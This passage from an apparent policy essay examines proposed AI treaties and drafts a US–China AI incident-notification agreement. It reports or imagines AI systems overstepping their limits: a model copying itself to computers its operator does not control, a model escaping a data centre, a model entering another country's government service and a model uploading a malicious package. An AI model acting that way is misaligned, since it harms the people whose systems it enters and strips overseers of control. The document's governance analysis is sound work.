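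The MIRI draft combines limits on training with limits on unmonitored chips. Owners could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a training run would need approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban on training begins. Someone could still cheat by linking many small groups of chips, so the draft also requires governments to watch for sales and transfers that could help build larger clusters.

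The numbers are explicitly guesses, and they go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At that rate of progress, a developer could match it a year later without crossing the 10²⁴ threshold. The proposed ban on research is partly meant to prevent this. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

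Verification in the MIRI draft is weak because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A party can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host must then give access within 24 hours, but only if every member of an executive council consents. The council initially consists of those two countries. The draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and encouraging both countries to use satellites and other intelligence. This arrangement may be realistic, since neither country would easily give an outside body the right to enter its most secret laboratories.

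The United States and China would also have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres to examine the code and data for every medium-sized training run before approving it. China has so far been unwilling to accept anything like this. Both governments would have to stop their companies from training new models above the limit, work out an arrangement for Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, and believe that superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify these measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

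Another obstacle is Article XII, which would let a state attack AI facilities as a last resort to prevent superintelligence and would require other parties not to treat a justified attack as aggression. According to the commentary, an agreement might leave this implicit. Removing the article would probably make the text easier to sign, but it would also remove the clear deterrent that the drafters want.

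The conditional treaty would be less disruptive at first, because companies could keep building larger models until an institute found an unacceptable risk. But it depends on institutes being able to recognise such a risk, and the British institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a model as safe. For security reasons, each institute may also have to test its own country's most sensitive models, so China would need to trust an American finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

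Governments would also have to settle the threshold that the conditional treaty leaves open. The thresholds in the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Leaving the number to experts is sensible if governments roughly agree on what they want to regulate, but otherwise the experts would only continue the same argument.

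Neither proposal is ready for ministers to sign. The MIRI draft still lacks several annexes. Its closing articles cover revision and withdrawal but not how the treaty would enter into force, even though some of its deadlines are counted from the date it does. The conditional treaty is closer to what cautious governments might consider, but a legal team would still have to write it.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with declarations and shared information rather than the full agreement. In the sequence they describe, governments then add secure communication channels and notice of large training runs, and impose limits only later. The US–China incident channel belongs near the start of this sequence, so rules for such a channel are probably the most useful text to prepare now.

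### A short text on AI incidents

The table contains an illustrative agreement that would require states to warn one another of a serious AI incident. Its basic duty comes from the 1986 nuclear notification convention. Square brackets mark points for governments to decide.

| Article | Draft wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contacts | Each party shall name an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour. | Settle now |
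| 2. Warning | A party that learns of a serious AI incident that has affected, or may affect, another party shall warn it within [24] hours. | Settle the duty now, leave the deadline in brackets |
| 3. Definition | A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control or authority and that meets a test in the annex. | Settle now, with the tests in the annex |
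| 4. Contents | The warning shall give the time, the systems affected and any steps that could protect others. The sender need not know the cause. | Settle now, with a standard form in the annex |
| 5. Replies | The recipient shall acknowledge a warning within [6][36] hours. The sender shall answer questions within [5] days, as far as it can. | Brackets |
| 6. Use | A warning is not an admission of fault. [The recipient shall not use technical details for commercial or military advantage.] | Settle the first sentence now |
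| 7. Companies | [Each party shall require developers and operators to report such incidents to its contact office within 12 hours.] | Brackets |
| 8. Shutdown | [On request, a party shall help to find and switch off copies of an escaped model.] | Brackets |
| 9. Start | The agreement enters into force once two states have consented to be bound. A state may apply it provisionally from signature. | Settle now |
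| 10. Annex | A change to the annex takes effect after [60] days unless [one-third] of the parties object. | Brackets |

The longer deadlines in Article 5 come from the MIRI draft, which gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because they considered the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days too slow for AI. But they wrote these deadlines for suspected treaty breaches. If a model is spreading across the internet, even 36 hours is a long time to wait for an answer, so Article 5 also keeps a shorter option.

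Article 7 is likely to cause the most trouble at home, because many governments would need a new law to comply with it. Without the article, though, a government could comply perfectly and still send no warnings if the company that knew about an incident had told nobody. Negotiators could let states join before passing the law, provided they set a date for doing so.

The annex might begin with these tests:

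- An AI system has entered a computer system in another country without permission.
- A model has copied itself to computers that its operator does not control.
- A government or company has withdrawn a model from service in an emergency because of what it did.

The last test adapts the failed 1986 proposal that would have required a warning whenever a nuclear accident led to emergency measures at home. Other countries can often see that a model has gone offline, even if they don't know why. But a company might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if doing so set off an international alert.

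Drafters can try the tests on past events, because mistakes are much easier to find before a disaster than in the week after one. The first test would cover the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government service in 2026, as long as both countries had joined. It might miss the malicious package that a Claude model uploaded to a public software repository, because anyone may upload software there. Adding a test for releasing malicious code would close that gap.

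An unfinished annex should not hold up the whole agreement, as has happened with the Pandemic Agreement. Negotiators could prevent this by adopting a rough first version of the annex with the main text and improving it later. If only the United States and China have joined, Article 10 lets either of them block a change. That would be frustrating, but neither country would sign an agreement that let the other rewrite its obligations.

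### From 72 hours to 150 days

Suppose the draft exists but no government has signed it when a model escapes from an American data centre and copies itself to computers in a dozen countries. A realistic timetable would have three deadlines.

- **72 hours:** The developer gives the US government what it knows and preserves its records. American cybersecurity officials warn their counterparts in the affected countries, using the form in Article 4. The American and Chinese leaders announce that they will follow Articles 1, 2, 4 and 6 at once as a political commitment. Their foreign ministries send the full draft to other governments with the brackets still in it.
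- **30 days:** AI institutes in the affected countries publish what they have established and propose changes to the annex. Government lawyers narrow the options in brackets, and leaders decide whether they want the shutdown article. A host government calls a conference. In 2027 this could be Britain, as president of the G20.
- **150 days:** Ministers adopt the text and sign it. Governments that can apply it provisionally do so that day, and the others send it to their parliaments. The contact offices then hold a joint exercise to find out whether anyone answers at three in the morning.

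The schedule is fast, but governments kept to a similar one after Chernobyl. The United States and China could move faster by themselves by putting most of the text into a memorandum that needs no ratification, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union used to set up their hotline.

Negotiating during the first 72 hours would be a mistake, because early reports are often wrong and officials will be busy trying to contain the damage. At that stage, governments need the text mainly as a checklist. The public commitment also gives leaders something definite to promise before other people demand retaliation or insist that nothing serious has happened.

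The 30-day deadline tests whether the calendar is still realistic. If the United States or China has not agreed to negotiate by then, a better draft is unlikely to persuade it. Other governments could still adopt the agreement among themselves, since Article 9 requires only two. They would gain a way to warn one another, but they might receive no warnings from the countries where most of the leading developers are.

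### The dangers of drafting early

A finished proposal gives its supporters an advantage after a shock, but it can lead governments to adopt the wrong text. Lifeboat rules meant for ocean liners, for example, suited the *Eastland* badly. A treaty against superintelligence would do little about a terrorist who used an ordinary model to attack a power grid, and the text above would be nearly useless against a designed pathogen. Dividing a text into modules reduces this risk only if somebody is willing to leave out the ones that don't fit. Before adopting a prepared article, officials should ask whether it would have prevented or limited the event that has just happened.

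Drafters may also know too little about the views of governments other than their own. Countries led by India, China and Brazil blocked discussion of the HFC proposals in 2011 (Skačanová, *Montreal Protocol*, 2012). The North American countries kept revising their text, and by 2015 they were describing it as a "starting point" with changes to meet objections from the previous year (EPA, *North American 2015 HFC Submission to the Montreal Protocol*, 2016). India eventually submitted its own draft.

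The North American and Indian texts differed in substance as well as wording. A Delhi research group, quoted in Eco-Business' *MOP concludes with hope to bring amendment to phase down HFCs*, judged the North American proposal the most ambitious of four but the least equitable, and the Indian one the reverse. According to IISD, technical advisers estimated that India's schedule for developing countries would prevent about a third as much warming pollution by 2050 as the North American one, while costing the fund that helps those countries nearly three times as much. Careful drafting could not have hidden a disagreement that large, but discovering it in 2009 instead of 2015 might have saved several years.

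MIRI's researchers sensibly gave China equal power in their draft treaty, but that is different from having Chinese officials help write it, as Soviet experts helped write the nuclear guidelines of the 1980s. Even informal talks would show which articles China would reject. But a government may refuse to discuss a draft if doing so seems to concede that it needs one.

Definitions in a prepared text can go out of date before it is used. The MIRI draft bases its limits on training, but some recent models improve by using more computing power when they answer a question. The draft also counts chips in units of the H100, which will eventually seem dated, though the unit may stay in use. Its definition of AI is instead so broad that, according to the commentary, it might need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers.

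Numbers in an annex are easier to change, but someone still has to change them, so a waiting draft needs an owner and a review date. The MIRI treaty proposal provides for a review conference every three years and acknowledges that this may be too slow. A yearly review would suit a draft that no government has adopted better, since it would take only some experts' time. The experts could test the draft against the year's incidents and delete whatever no longer made sense.

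Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. Wilkinson and colleagues see an advantage in drafting during quiet times because it requires neither immediate spending nor agreement on the most contentious questions. But a government that wants to avoid those questions can fund a working group, welcome its report and commission another draft while telling critics that it takes the problem seriously.

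The *North American amendment proposal to phase down use of HFCs* (2011) moved the proposed start of the first HFC limits for developed countries from 2013 to 2015, but the limits did not begin until 2019. Some of the delay was useful because negotiators spent it winning over countries with real objections. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept selling equipment that would use the gases for years.

The best protection against this excuse is to separate the provisions that have to wait from those that do not. Limits on training may well require a shock, or at least a large change in how governments see the danger. Contact offices, a standard warning form and a rule that a warning is not an admission of fault can be agreed without either. The United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel, so they could adopt those parts now and leave the rest in brackets. If they hold back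 the whole text until a serious accident, they will have no agreed way to warn each other about it.
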